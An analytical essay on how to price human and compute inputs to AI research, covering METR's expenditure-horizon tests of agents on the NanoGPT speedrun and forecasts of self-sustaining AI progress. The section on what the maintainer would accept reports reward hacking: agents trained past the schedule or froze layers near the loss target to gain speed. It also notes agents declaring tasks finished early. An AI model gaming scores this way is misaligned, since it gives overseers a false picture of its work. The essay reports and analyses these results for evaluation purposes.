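Anthropic seems to violate the second condition. It told investors that it had "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment", with more demand from customers than it could serve, and Tom's Hardware reports that it buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. If an extra dollar of compute would be worth $2 to a laboratory that can't get it in time, compute should count double. A 5-to-1 ratio of compute to labour then becomes 10 to 1, and the elasticity for labour is about 9% rather than 17%.

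Labour's share can also err in the other direction and understate its elasticity. This happens when attracting one more researcher means raising everyone's pay, because the laboratory then stops hiring while another researcher is still worth well over the average wage.

Even when the conditions hold, the labour share applies only to small changes. Extending it to large ones requires assuming that the elasticity stays constant as the laboratory changes its mix of inputs. On that assumption, doubling the number of researchers without adding compute would raise research effort by 12% with a labour share of 17%, and by 22% with a share of 29%. The gain would be smaller if the new researchers had to wait for GPUs.

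Managers could help check these figures. Cunningham and colleagues propose asking them how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The answers would be opinions, but they wouldn't depend on the price of either input.

### Wages, compute prices and substitution

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used prices to estimate how easily laboratories can replace labour with compute. They collected 27 yearly observations on OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. For DeepMind up to 2023 and OpenAI from 2016 to 2018, they divided staff spending in the companies' accounts by headcount. They filled in the other wages from job advertisements, pay websites and news reports, and took the price of compute from GPU rental rates. They then estimated

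$$\ln\left(\frac{K}{H}\right) = \sigma \ln\left(\frac{w}{p}\right) + \text{constant}$$

where K is research compute, H is the number of staff, w is the wage and p is the price of compute. The *elasticity of substitution*, σ, describes how strongly laboratories respond when labour becomes more expensive relative to compute.

Whitfill and Wu's main estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, was 2.58, meaning that a 10% rise in the relative wage goes with about 28% more compute per person. But as frontier models grow, a realistic experiment needs more compute. When they allowed for this by counting experiments near the scale of the latest models, they got −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that additional researchers are useless without additional experiments.

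The two estimates lead to opposite forecasts. If σ is above 1, a large supply of AI researchers could keep speeding up progress with a fixed amount of research compute. If σ is below 1, the fixed compute eventually limits progress, however many AI researchers there are.

Constant pricing errors cancel in this method too. Whitfill and Wu assumed that salary was 40% of total pay wherever they had only salary data, and noted that any other constant fraction would give the same estimate. But the fraction probably hasn't been constant. At OpenAI's British subsidiary, wages were only 34% of staff costs in 2025. If equity became a larger share of pay between 2014 and 2024, the wages they used rise too slowly, and their estimate of 2.58 is probably too high.

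Whitfill and Wu also assumed that research compute was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. You's estimate for the same year implies nine times as much compute for experiments as for final training runs, although his figure for experiments probably includes some compute that the press report classed as training. Even an error that large would cancel out in the main estimate if it were the same every year. However, they warn that the version based on frontier experiments "could be badly wrong" if the ratio changed, because a constant ratio implies that laboratories never became able to run more of these experiments.

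The price of compute makes more difference. When Whitfill and Wu calculated it differently, the main estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89. They describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar, but this change moves the estimate from above 1 to below it, and with a standard error of 0.10, the new estimate is compatible with values on either side of 1.

### From prices to a forecast of acceleration

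Cunningham and colleagues use returns and shares to ask whether AI progress could become *self-sustaining*, meaning that AI systems speed up their own improvement without any growth in human labour or compute. In a note for METR (2026), two of the authors explain that METR wants to know whether to expect an acceleration because it assesses the risks of future systems. In their model, progress becomes self-sustaining when

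$$r \times \varepsilon_{R,C} \times \varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

The first term is the return to research effort. The second is how much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable, and the third is how much capability rises when training becomes more efficient. The measure of capability is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score.

They set r at 1 because they estimate that efficiency and research effort both triple every year. They measure the growth of effort from headcount and the number of chips. Both have roughly tripled each year, so their weighted average has too, whatever labour's share of the cost, and they don't need to put a price on labour.

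Cunningham and colleagues estimate the third term at about 6.5, so the condition holds if one more point on the index raises research effort by at least 15%. Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them four times as productive, after the company's models had gained 16 points in a little over a year. That is 9% per point, which is below the threshold even though Cunningham and colleagues think the staff's figure is very likely too high.

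If r were 0.5, the threshold would double to 31%. For 9% to be enough, r would have to be about 1.8, and research effort would have to have grown only 1.9-fold a year instead of threefold. An analyst could easily get the 1.9-fold figure by dividing a budget that had grown fourfold by a wage that had slightly more than doubled. The opposite error is also possible. OpenAI said in July 2026 that coding agents' share of its research compute had grown 100-fold in six months. If that makes total research effort grow faster than threefold a year, r is below 1 unless efficiency growth has also sped up.

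The price of inference affects the second term. Cunningham and colleagues show that, under the conditions for reading a share as an elasticity, this term equals inference's share of research spending multiplied by γ, which compares the value of a more capable model with the value of running more copies of the same one. They estimate γ at 0.15 to 0.3. Even at 0.3, inference would have to make up about half of research spending for the term to reach the 15% threshold. They know of almost no public data on inference's actual share.

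Inference's share of research spending also depends on whether the analyst uses list prices or what the laboratory pays to run its own models. Suppose the share is 60% at list prices. With γ at 0.3, one more point on the index raises research effort by 18%, which is enough for self-sustaining progress. If running the models costs the laboratory half the list price, the share falls to 43% and the effect to 13%, too little for progress to sustain itself.

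## Comparing an agent's cost with the human cost

To compare AI agents with the human cost of about $2,500 per 1% improvement, METR ran six AI models on the NanoGPT speedrun. The models included GPT-5, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Opus 4.8. Each had a budget of up to $10,000 over five days.

### How METR ran the agents

The agents started from record 78, set in March 2026 with a training time of 85.56 seconds. METR had first tried starting from record 12, from November 2024, but the models already knew some of the later records. Opus 4.7, for example, wrote that it would "apply known speedrun improvements" and then turned to the idea behind record 14. Most models' training data ended before record 78. Opus 4.8's training data extended to May 2026, but the model showed no knowledge of later records when METR asked about them.

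Agents often declare a task finished before trying very hard, so METR's software pushed them to continue until they had used a large allowance of tokens. METR told them to explore each idea with a few training runs and to confirm the promising ones with eight runs each.

Training times are noisy, so an agent that tries hundreds of variants and keeps the fastest will keep some that were just lucky. METR therefore re-ran every solution with a claimed improvement more than 40 times, along with the three best from each $500 of spending. The gains of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 disappeared, so both had a horizon of $0. The estimated gains from GPT-5.5's main changes added up to about 1.7%, but its final solution was only about 1% faster when re-measured.

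The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. The two best did as follows.

| | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Re-measured speedup | About 1% | About 1.5% |
| Expenditure horizon | $2,300 | $3,300 |
| Share of the speedup the contest's maintainer would accept | 50% | 60% |
| Accepted speedup | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Human cost of the accepted speedup | $1,250 | $2,250 |

An agent's horizon can't exceed the human cost of its best result. Opus 4.8's best result, 1.5%, would cost $3,750 in human labour, so cheaper experiments could raise its horizon from $3,300 to $3,750 at most, unless they also led it to new improvements. This supports METR's view that a more efficient setup wouldn't change the horizons dramatically, even though experiments made up most of the agents' costs.

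At its horizon of $3,300, Opus 4.8 had gained about 1.3%. If it spent the full $10,000, the last $6,700 added about 0.2%, a gain that would have cost roughly $500 in human labour.

METR made only one long run per model, so its error bands reflect noise in the timings but not variation between runs. The gap between the horizons of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 corresponds to about 0.4% of the training time, or a third of a second, so one lucky idea could have reversed their order.

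METR also read each model's whole cost curve from a single run. An agent that expects to work for days may begin with slow, ambitious experiments that an agent with $1,000 would avoid. In its survey of capability metrics, METR recommends telling both people and agents their budget in advance, and warns that a point partway through a long run is comparable to a separate short run only if expectations about the future don't affect the work. The early parts of the curves may therefore understate what the agents could do with a small budget.

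### What the maintainer would accept

The speedrun's maintainer reviewed the ideas of the two best models and judged about 70% of them good enough to merge into the contest's code. Some of the larger gains came from ideas he rejected. Opus 4.8 gained 0.55% by continuing training past the end of the schedule until the loss touched the target, and GPT-5.5 gained 0.5% by freezing part of the network once the loss was within about 0.001 of the target. METR treats both as *reward hacking*, raising a score without doing what the score is supposed to measure.

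Other ideas were real improvements. Opus 4.8 shortened the training schedule by 60 steps and gave a larger share of it to the final stage, which uses longer passages of text. GPT-5.5 found a delay by studying its training logs and rewrote the code that supplies data to the GPUs. The maintainer called this the "coolest one" of the batch. But most of the agents' effort went into small adjustments to settings. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants of its solution, and the maintainer thought this kind of "fiddling with knobs" would be less useful for training other models.

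Counting only the accepted speedup lowers the highest possible horizons to $2,250 for Opus 4.8 and $1,250 for GPT-5.5. METR's headline figures don't include this correction, but it makes the comparison fairer, because the human records behind the $2,500 rate all had to be accepted too.

Record 78 also contained some improvements made by AI, including record 72. Agents had therefore made some of the easiest gains before METR's runs began, which probably shortened the horizons slightly.

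### Newer models

The six models METR included are no longer the best available. The Decoder reports that METR left out the newer Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5. GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 have come out since. No expenditure horizon for any of these newer models appears to be public.

Anthropic claims that Opus 5 needs 26% fewer steps on average for similar performance, according to The Decoder. Fewer steps alone would barely change the horizon on the speedrun, since Opus 4.8's horizon would have risen by only $450 even if its experiments had been free. A much longer horizon would require a model that finds improvements Opus 4.8 missed.

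Other tests give newer agents fixed budgets but don't measure what people would achieve with the same money. In *RSIGym* (2026), six agents tried to improve a small open model, with $500 for each run. Opus 5 got the best overall result while spending less than Opus 5.5, and GPT-6 Sol used only 6.5% of its budget. Doubling the budget to $1,000 gave mixed results for the two agents that tried again.

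Longer runs helped on harder problems in *Infrathon* (2026), a benchmark in which agents speed up the software that AI systems run on. GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 received a fixed number of GPU-hours, to use either on one long run or on two or four short runs, with only the best short run counted. The long run did better in nine of 12 comparisons, including all four on complete systems. On individual operations, the best of four short runs did slightly better. The newest agents can therefore use a large budget productively, at least on some problems, but measuring a horizon would require knowing whether people use the same budget better.

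An expenditure horizon also measures only what agents do alone. In its October report on Anthropic, quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that the company is improving its models about twice as fast as before, probably mostly because of AI. Anthropic told METR that the speedup came mainly from AI assisting researchers and less from fully autonomous work. Agents with short horizons can therefore speed up research a great deal.

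### Why the curves cross

In the apple-picking model of Cunningham and Shetty, the agent's curve flattens because, unlike people, the agent can reach only some of the improvements.

Suppose that an agent can find 40% of the remaining improvements. Each $1,000 spent on people finds about 10% of whatever is left, and the agent searches ten times as fast within its reach. With x in thousands of dollars, the shares found are

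$$\text{agent: } 0.4\,(1-e^{-x}) \qquad \text{people: } 1-e^{-0.1x}$$

At first, the agent finds four times as much per dollar as people do. But it can never find more than 40%, and people overtake it at about $5,070 of spending, which is the agent's expenditure horizon.

A laboratory should stop paying for the agent well before that. The agent's next dollar becomes worth less than a dollar spent on people once spending on the agent reaches

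$$\frac{1}{r_A}\,\ln\left[\left(\frac{r_A}{r_H}-1\right)\frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}\right]$$

where λ is the share within the agent's reach and r_A and r_H are the two search rates. In the example, λ is 0.4, r_A is 1 and r_H is 0.1, so the formula gives ln 6, or about $1,790.

The horizon depends on the work others have already done on the problem. Earlier human work removes easy and hard improvements in the same proportion, so it leaves the horizon unchanged, whereas earlier agent work removes only the easy ones. If somebody has already spent $1,790 on this agent, it can make only a tenth of the remaining improvements, and a new measurement from that point would give a horizon of zero even though the agent is as capable as before.

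The model also predicts that progress from autonomous agents comes in jumps. Each new generation can make slightly harder advances than the last, quickly makes those within its ability, and then stalls.

In RE-Bench, METR's 2024 comparison of AI agents with machine-learning experts, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts when both had two hours. The experts scored slightly higher than the agents with eight hours and twice as high with 32. RE-Bench also plotted scores against cost, but its dollar figures left out the GPU time for experiments.

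The newer models METR tested fit a strict ceiling less well. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.2 kept gaining roughly the same amount each time their spending doubled, into the thousands of dollars. Their curves would still cross the human line, because a straight line eventually overtakes any curve on which each further gain costs twice as much as the last. But there would be no fixed spending level at which the agent stopped improving.

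Cunningham and Shetty also leave out the possibility that human discoveries create new, easy improvements for agents to make. For example, after somebody invents an optimiser such as Muon, an agent can tune its settings. If so, a laboratory would keep returning to its agents after each human advance, and the agents' total contribution would be larger than an estimate from one run.

Their essay estimates in one place that agents in March 2026 could do tasks that take a professional about a week, and in another place about a month. It describes the longer figure as a very loose reading of the evidence. METR's best result in July was lower, at $3,300, which at METR's wage is 22 hours of work, or less than three working days.

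Cunningham (2026) argues in *Expenditure on Agents* that agents can usually either do a task more cheaply than people or not do it at all. METR's runs are roughly consistent with this. Beyond its horizon, Opus 4.8 was still improving, but each further 1% cost more than $30,000. For a laboratory that can hire people to achieve the same gain for $2,500, that is much the same as no improvement.

If he is right, spending on agents is a poor guide to their value. A company that spends on agents until the last dollar brings back exactly one dollar of value will have

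$$\frac{\text{total value}}{\text{total spending}} = \frac{1}{\varepsilon}$$

where ε is the elasticity of that value with respect to spending. With an elasticity of 0.25, $1 million spent on agents produces $4 million of value. The derivation assumes that the value of agents' work simply adds to the value of human work, which is doubtful when researchers spend much of their day directing agents.

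### Cost saving and the cost ratio

At the expenditure horizon, people and the agent cost the same, so using the agent saves nothing. METR's survey defines the *cost saving* as the largest gap between what a result would cost with people and what the agent charges for it:

$$\Delta x = \max_{x\ge 0}\left\{s_H^{-1}(s_A(x)) - x\right\}$$

Here s_H⁻¹(s_A(x)) is the amount people would need to match what the agent achieves with x dollars. The *cost ratio* compares the two costs at one chosen result, s:

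$$\text{cost ratio} = \frac{s_H^{-1}(s)}{s_A^{-1}(s)}$$

A ratio of 2 means that people cost twice as much as the agent. The apple-picking example gives these values.

| Share of improvements found | People alone | Agent alone | Saving | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1,050 | $290 | $770 | 3.7 |
| 20% | $2,230 | $690 | $1,540 | 3.2 |
| 33% | $4,050 | $1,790 | $2,260 | 2.3 |
| 39% | $4,940 | $3,690 | $1,250 | 1.3 |
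| 50% | $6,930 | Out of reach | None | None |

The agent saves the most, $2,260, when the laboratory has spent $1,790 on it, which is also the point at which the laboratory should switch to people. That saving is less than half of the agent's $5,070 horizon. The saving and the horizon are closer when an agent makes nearly all of its progress at once and then stops. An agent that gained 1.5% for $100 and nothing afterwards would have a horizon of $3,750 at METR's human rate and a saving of $3,650.

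METR considers the saving a somewhat better measure of an agent's economic value, but prefers the horizon because it is easier to explain and estimate. To estimate the saving, an analyst has to find where the agent's curve flattens to the slope of the human line, which is hard when the curve is noisy and has a few sudden steps.

Calculating the cost ratio takes only one point on each curve, but the ratio can vary a lot with the chosen result. In the table, it falls from 3.7 to 1.3 as the target rises. It stays the same at every target only if the agent's curve is the human curve with all costs multiplied by a constant. If Opus 4.8 needed its whole $10,000 to reach a gain of 1.5%, its ratio in that run fell from 1 at a gain of 1.3% to below 0.4 at 1.5%.

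### If agents win at every budget

Suppose each further 1% cost $500 with an agent and still cost $2,500 with people. The expenditure horizon would have no finite value. The cost saving would grow by $2,000 with every 1%, while the cost ratio would stay at 5.

METR suggests that analysts could then describe agents as they now describe people, by the price of each 1% of improvement or by an elasticity. They would no longer need a human curve to compare two agents.

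An experiment with a limited budget can't show that the curves never cross. If an agent is still ahead of people when a $10,000 budget runs out, its horizon is above $10,000, but the curves may cross at $12,000 or $1 million.

Cunningham and colleagues call research *automatable* when AI, working on its own and at equal cost, can make improvements at least as good as those of human researchers. An agent that wins at every budget on the speedrun would meet this definition for that task. Concluding that AI research as a whole is automatable would require similar results across many problems, including those where progress is hard to quantify.

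### Are agents becoming as expensive as people?

METR's time horizons show that agents can complete increasingly long tasks, and Ord asks whether the cost of those tasks has been rising faster than their length. If agents can complete tasks three times as long each year and each task costs three times as much, their cost relative to people stays the same. If the cost rises fivefold each year, agents become more expensive relative to people, even though they can complete longer tasks.

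He measures this with an agent's *hourly cost*, which is the cost of attempting a task at the limit of the agent's ability divided by the time a person would need for the task. His data come from a chart that METR published with its evaluation of GPT-5. The chart plots each model's time horizon against the money spent on tokens. The human line is nearly straight, while the models' curves flatten.

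For each model, Ord found the point on the curve with the lowest hourly cost, which ranged from $0.40 for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $40 for OpenAI's o3. Longer tasks cost much more per hour. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, the same as Ord's figure for a human engineer. o3 cost $350 an hour on tasks at its limit of about an hour and a half.

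Ord also found that models with longer time horizons tended to have higher hourly costs. He concludes that part of METR's trend comes from unsustainable growth in spending, and that practical uses of agents will fall further and further behind the trend.

Ord calls his evidence moderate and lists several weaknesses. The chart covers few models, and he didn't plot their hourly costs against their release dates. METR's prices for the OpenAI models seem to have been estimates based on an older model, o1, so the true costs may have been several times lower. If GPT-5's true cost were a third of the estimate, its two-hour tasks would cost $40 an hour. Some models also submitted their answers only when their budget had almost run out, which makes it hard to see where their curves flatten.

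Other analyses consider only successful runs and find much lower costs. In METR's original time-horizon paper, Kwa and colleagues compared the token cost of each successful run with the wages of a person doing the same task, and found that more than 80% of the runs cost less than a tenth of those wages. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimates that successful runs cost about 3% as much as human labour.

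Looking only at successful runs makes agents seem cheaper, because it leaves out the money spent on failures and because successes are more common on short, easy tasks. But failures would have to be very expensive to close a gap this large. If half of all runs fail and a failure costs as much as a success, the total cost per success is 6% of the human price. If a failure costs five times as much, the figure is 18%.

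Redwood also found that capping spending at 1/32 of human cost did little to slow the growth of time horizons. This is better evidence than the 3% figure, because a cap limits the cost of failures as well as successes. If half of runs fail, a success under this cap would cost at most 1/16 of the human cost, including the failed runs.

Both findings can be true, because Ord's highest costs come from the ends of the models' curves. By his figures, limiting GPT-5 to about a tenth of human cost would shorten the tasks it can handle from two hours to 45 minutes. At the seven-month doubling time that METR's *Featured Research* gives for its original trend, the cost limit amounts to a delay of about ten months. Ord's prediction requires that delay to grow with each new generation. His chart lacks the release dates needed to show this, and Redwood's test, which measures the trend directly, suggests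 that the delay has been fairly stable.

All of these figures include the cost of tokens but not of experiments, so they could be far too low for research in which each idea needs a large training run.

### Charging for failures

The simplest way to include failures is to divide the cost of an attempt by the probability that it succeeds. Erol and colleagues (2025), whose work METR's survey describes, call the result the *cost of pass*:

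$$\text{cost of pass} = \frac{\text{cost of one attempt}}{\text{probability of success}}$$

On the computer-use benchmark *CLASHarness* (2026), GPT-6 Astra cost about $5 per attempt but solved fewer than three tasks in ten, so each solved task cost $17.46. Among ten other models, the cost per solved task ranged from $0.72 to $39.54.

Better reliability can lower the cost per completed task even when prices stay the same. TechRadar reports that OpenAI's agents completed 35% of research tasks of four to eight hours without human help in October 2026, up from 13% in March. If an attempt cost $100 in both months, the cost per completed task fell from about $770 to $290.

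Erol and colleagues also compare the best model with a human expert on each problem and count whichever costs less. If an attempt costs $20 and an expert costs $150, a model that succeeds half the time costs $40 per success, which is less than the expert. A model that succeeds a tenth of the time costs $200 per success, so the expert should do the work.

Cost of pass treats repeated attempts at a task as independent, which is often wrong. A 50% success rate can mean that an agent has an even chance on every task, or that it always solves half of them and never solves the rest. In the second case, the cost of pass for the unsolved half is infinite, because retries never succeed. At Ord's $120 an hour, each GPT-5 attempt at a two-hour task costs $240. With a 50% success rate and independent retries, a success costs $480 on average, twice the human price. If half the tasks are impossible for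 GPT-5, a laboratory pays for the failed attempts and then pays people to do those tasks.

### Charging for checking and rework

Retrying until something works also requires a way to recognise success. The speedrun has a timer and a target, but most work needs a person to read it. In GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues allow for this by adding the cost of an expert's review and of redoing the work when the model's version isn't good enough, as METR's survey notes. For a single attempt, the expected cost is

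$$m + r + (1-w)\,h$$

where m is the cost of running the model, r is the cost of the review, w is the probability that the model's work is acceptable and h is the cost of having a person do the task. GDPval estimates w by how often experts prefer the model's work to a professional's.

The average GDPval task cost $361 when a person did it. Suppose the model costs $2 per task, review costs $90, and 40% of the model's work is acceptable. If a person redoes the rest, the expected cost is $92 plus 60% of $361, or about $309, a saving of 14%. Without the review cost, the cost of pass would be $2 divided by 40%, or $5, which would make a person look 72 times as expensive as the model.

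Using the model saves money only if

$$w > \frac{m+r}{h}$$

In the example, this means a success rate above 25%. Making the model free would hardly change this requirement, since review accounts for nearly all of the $92. Halving the review time would lower the threshold to 13%. For work of this kind, an agent whose results people can check quickly is worth more than one with cheaper tokens.

The calculation can overstate the model's cost, because a person who takes over a failed attempt may be able to keep part of it. It can also understate the cost, because it assumes that the reviewer catches every failure and that a failure costs nothing beyond the rework. Ord points out that a failed attempt is sometimes much worse than no attempt. If one in 20 of the model's results contained a mistake that the reviewer missed and that cost $1,000 to fix, the expected cost would rise by $50, to $359,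 eliminating the saving.

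## What happens when the human cost is multiplied by a constant

METR's estimate of $2,500 for each 1% improvement could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more. An analyst can correct or test the estimated human cost by multiplying it by a constant, the *rescaling factor* k. Pricing the labour at a junior researcher's fully loaded rate gives a k of about 2, which raises the cost of each 1% to $5,100. Pricing it at the average cost of an employee at OpenAI's British subsidiary gives a k of 10.

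METR considers its method fairly robust to errors that multiply the human cost by a constant, because they are likely to preserve the models' horizons relative to each other. There is also a budget at which people and the agent achieve the same improvement. Such an error should change that budget more than it changes the improvement, so METR expects the improvement to be "relatively stable".

### Deriving the two claims

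As before, people achieve an improvement of s_H(x) = x/c with a budget of x dollars. Suppose the agent achieves

$$s_A(x) = a\,x^{\varepsilon}$$

where a sets the overall level of its curve and ε is its elasticity, which is at least 0 and below 1. Setting the two equal gives the expenditure horizon:

$$a\,(x^*)^{\varepsilon} = \frac{x^*}{c} \quad\Rightarrow\quad x^* = (a\,c)^{1/(1-\varepsilon)}$$

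Replacing c with kc multiplies the horizon by k^(1/(1−ε)). The improvement at the crossing is the horizon divided by the human cost rate, so it changes by that factor divided by k, which is k^(ε/(1−ε)). If people turn out to cost four times as much as the analyst thought, the results are:

| Agent's elasticity | Horizon grows by a factor of | Improvement at the crossing grows by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
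| 0 | 4 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 6.3 | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 16 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 256 | 64 |

An agent with an elasticity of 0 makes all its progress at once and gains nothing from further spending. People need four times as much money to match it, so the horizon quadruples and the improvement stays the same. With an elasticity of 0.5, the agent keeps improving while people catch up more slowly, so the crossing moves much further out.

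When the human curve is a straight line, the improvement always changes by less than the budget, whatever the shape of the agent's curve, but the change can still be large. If the agent's elasticity is 0.5, the improvement grows in proportion to the human cost, and at 0.75 it grows far more than that. METR expects the improvement to be stable, which is right only if the agent's elasticity is small.

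The claim about relative horizons depends on the models having the same elasticity, which METR gives as an example of when it would hold. The ratio between two horizons is then (a₁/a₂)^(1/(1−ε)), where a₁ and a₂ are the levels of the two agents' curves. The human cost has dropped out. If the elasticities differ, rescaling multiplies the ratio by

$$k^{\frac{1}{1-\varepsilon_1}-\frac{1}{1-\varepsilon_2}}$$

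For elasticities of 0.5 and 0, the exponent is 2 − 1 = 1, so quadrupling the human cost quadruples the ratio between the horizons.

### When the ranking reverses

Suppose model A gains 1% almost immediately and then stops, while model B gains 0.02·√x percent after spending x dollars. B is slower at first but keeps improving.

| Human cost of 1% | Horizon of A | Horizon of B |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $1,000 | $400 |
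| $2,500 | $2,500 | $2,500 |
| $5,100 | $5,100 | $10,400 |
| $10,000 | $10,000 | $40,000 |

At METR's rate, models A and B have equal horizons. At the fully loaded rate, B's horizon is twice as long as A's, and at $1,000 it is less than half as long as A's.

The agents' ranking changes because their curves cross, at a budget of $2,500 and a gain of 1%. If one agent did at least as well as another at every budget, its horizon could never be shorter, whatever the human cost. An analyst can therefore check a ranking without knowing the human cost, by plotting the agents' curves together to see whether they cross.

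Real agent curves also rise in steps, because an agent finds one improvement at a time, so a small change in the human cost can make the horizon jump. Suppose an agent gains 0.2% almost at once, then nothing more until it reaches 1.3% at $2,000. If people cost $1,500 per 1%, they reach 1.33% for $2,000, just ahead of the agent, and the horizon is only $300. If people cost $1,600 per 1%, about 7% more, they reach only 1.25% for $2,000, so the agent is ahead and the horizon is $2,080, about seven times as long.

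### METR's sensitivity table

METR recalculated the horizons of its two best models with human costs of $1,000, $2,500 and $10,000 per 1% of improvement. Dividing each horizon by the human cost gives the improvement at the crossing.

| Human cost of 1% | Opus 4.8 horizon | Opus 4.8 improvement | GPT-5.5 horizon | GPT-5.5 improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | 0.12% | $160 | 0.16% |
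| $2,500 | $3,300 | 1.32% | $2,300 | 0.92% |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | 1.44% | $9,400 | 0.94% |

METR describes the order of the models as "roughly preserved", but it flips at the lowest rate, where GPT-5.5 has the longer horizon. The flip may be noise, because the two improvements differ by only 0.04 percentage points, or about 0.03 seconds of training time. The ratio is fairly stable at the two higher rates, where Opus 4.8's horizon is 1.4 and 1.5 times as long as GPT-5.5's.

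Raising the human cost from $1,000 to $2,500 makes Opus 4.8's horizon 27.5 times as long, while raising it from $2,500 to $10,000 makes it only 4.4 times as long. Putting these factors into the formula gives an average elasticity of 0.72 over the first range and 0.06 over the second. For GPT-5.5, the figures are 0.66 and 0.02. All four elasticities are rough because each model had only one run, but they show where the curves flatten. Cunningham and colleagues similarly interpret METR's results as showing that progress roughly levels off in the low thousands of dollars per run.

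Opus 4.8's improvement at the crossing is stable only where its curve is flat. This improvement rises by 9% between the two higher rates but elevenfold between the two lower ones.

METR's central rate of $2,500 is close to the bend, so the direction of an error matters. If the rate is too high, the true horizons could be a small fraction of the published ones. If it is too low, which METR thinks is more likely, the horizons grow roughly in proportion to the human cost. At the fully loaded rate of $5,100, Opus 4.8's improvement at the crossing must be between 1.32% and 1.44%, which puts its horizon between $6,700 and $7,300.

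The apple-picking model of Cunningham and Shetty has the same asymmetry. In the earlier example, where the agent could reach 40% of the improvements, its horizon was $5,070. Doubling the human cost almost exactly doubles the horizon, to $10,200, while halving the human cost lowers it to $2,200. Cutting the human cost to a quarter eliminates the horizon, because people then find improvements as fast as the agent from the first dollar and don't run out of them.

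### Where the $14,400 comes from

METR's runs stopped at about $10,000, so Opus 4.8 never spent $14,400. At a human cost of $10,000 per 1%, people would have gained only 1% by the time the run ended, and the agent was still ahead. The run alone shows only that the horizon is above $10,000.

METR doesn't explain how it got the higher figure. The figure is consistent with assuming that Opus 4.8 had gained 1.44% by the end of the run and would gain nothing more. People would need $14,400 to match that gain, which is close to the 1.5% METR reports for Opus 4.8's final solution. GPT-5.5's $9,400 doesn't depend on such an assumption because it falls within the budget.

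The assumption makes little difference if the agent would have continued at the slow pace of the last part of its run. Extending that pace gives a horizon of about $14,800. But at this human cost, each further 0.1% adds at least $1,000 to the horizon. One more idea as good as Opus 4.8's shortened training schedule, which was worth at least 0.6%, would have raised the horizon above $20,000.

The table also counts improvements that the speedrun's maintainer would reject. For these two models, excluding those improvements shortens the horizons by roughly as much as using the fully loaded rate lengthens them. GPT-5.5's total gain of about 1% would cost $2,500 in human labour at METR's rate. The 0.5% that the maintainer would accept would cost $2,550 at the fully loaded rate. For Opus 4.8, the figures are $3,750 and about $4,600.

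### Measures that depend less on the human price

Multiplying the human cost by k also multiplies the cost ratio at a fixed result by k. The factor is the same for every model, so rescaling can't change the order or relative size of two models' ratios, even if the models have different elasticities. Model B needs $2,500 to reach 1%, so its cost ratio is 1 at METR's rate and about 2 at the fully loaded rate. The ranking can still depend on which result the analyst chooses to compare.

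Fixing the agent's budget instead works equally well. METR's survey of capability metrics defines *human-equivalent expenditure* as the amount people would need to spend to match what an agent achieves with a given budget. Opus 4.8 achieves 1.44% with $10,000, and people would need to spend $3,600 to match that at METR's rate, or about $7,300 at the fully loaded rate. An analyst can also state the amount as 23 hours of human work, which requires no wage estimate.

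The cost saving is no more robust to this change than the horizon. If an agent's gains follow a power law with exponent ε, multiplying the human cost by k multiplies both the horizon and the saving by k^(1/(1−ε)). Models A and B have equal horizons at a human cost of $2,500 per 1%, but A saves nearly $2,500 and B saves at most $625. Their savings are equal only at a human cost of $10,000 per 1%.

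Converting the horizon to hours can remove an error in the wage. If people need h hours for each 1% at a wage of w, then c = hw, and the horizon in hours is

$$\frac{x^*}{w} = h \times s_A(x^*)$$

The horizon in hours is therefore as stable as the improvement at the crossing. METR's $3,300 horizon for Opus 4.8 equals 22 hours at $150 an hour. At a wage of $320, the horizon would be about $7,000, which is again about 22 hours. But if the true wage were $62.50 and each 1% cost $1,000, the horizon would be $120, or less than 2 hours. The conversion works only where the agent's curve is flat and the analyst uses the same wage in both steps. Dividing the $7,000 by $150, for example, would give 47 hours instead of 22.

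This doesn't help with an error in the hours themselves. If each 1% really took 32 hours, Opus 4.8's horizon would be between 42 and 46 hours of work.

A wage error multiplies the human cost by the same factor only if labour is the whole cost. If labour is 38% of the total, as in the rough estimate for Anthropic, doubling the wage raises the human cost by 38%.

Errors in the agent's cost matter less when its curve is flat. Multiplying the agent's costs by m multiplies its horizon by m^(−ε/(1−ε)). When the elasticity ε is 0, this factor is 1, so cheaper tokens or experiments don't change the horizon. When ε is 0.5, halving the agent's costs doubles its horizon.

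Some conclusions don't depend much on the wage because it scales both sides of the comparison. The Decoder calls METR's horizons tiny next to the estimated $250,000 of human effort on the whole speedrun. Opus 4.8's horizon is 1.3% of that total. At the fully loaded rate, the horizon rises to about $7,000 and the total to about $530,000, so the share is still 1.3%.

### How large an error a comparison can withstand

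Where an agent is far cheaper than people, even a large error in pricing human labour won't change which is cheaper. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well AI models and human experts design and interpret experiments on eight machine-learning tasks. The model or expert decides what to try, and a separate coding agent writes the code. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours on one H100 GPU.

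Jaffe and Sherburn plot performance against spending for four tasks, on which Opus 5.5 did better than the best human expert at lower cost. The curves didn't cross within the budgets tested, so Jaffe and Sherburn describe the model's expenditure horizon as "not well-defined". An average attempt cost $282 with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with a human expert, whose time they priced at $119 an hour.

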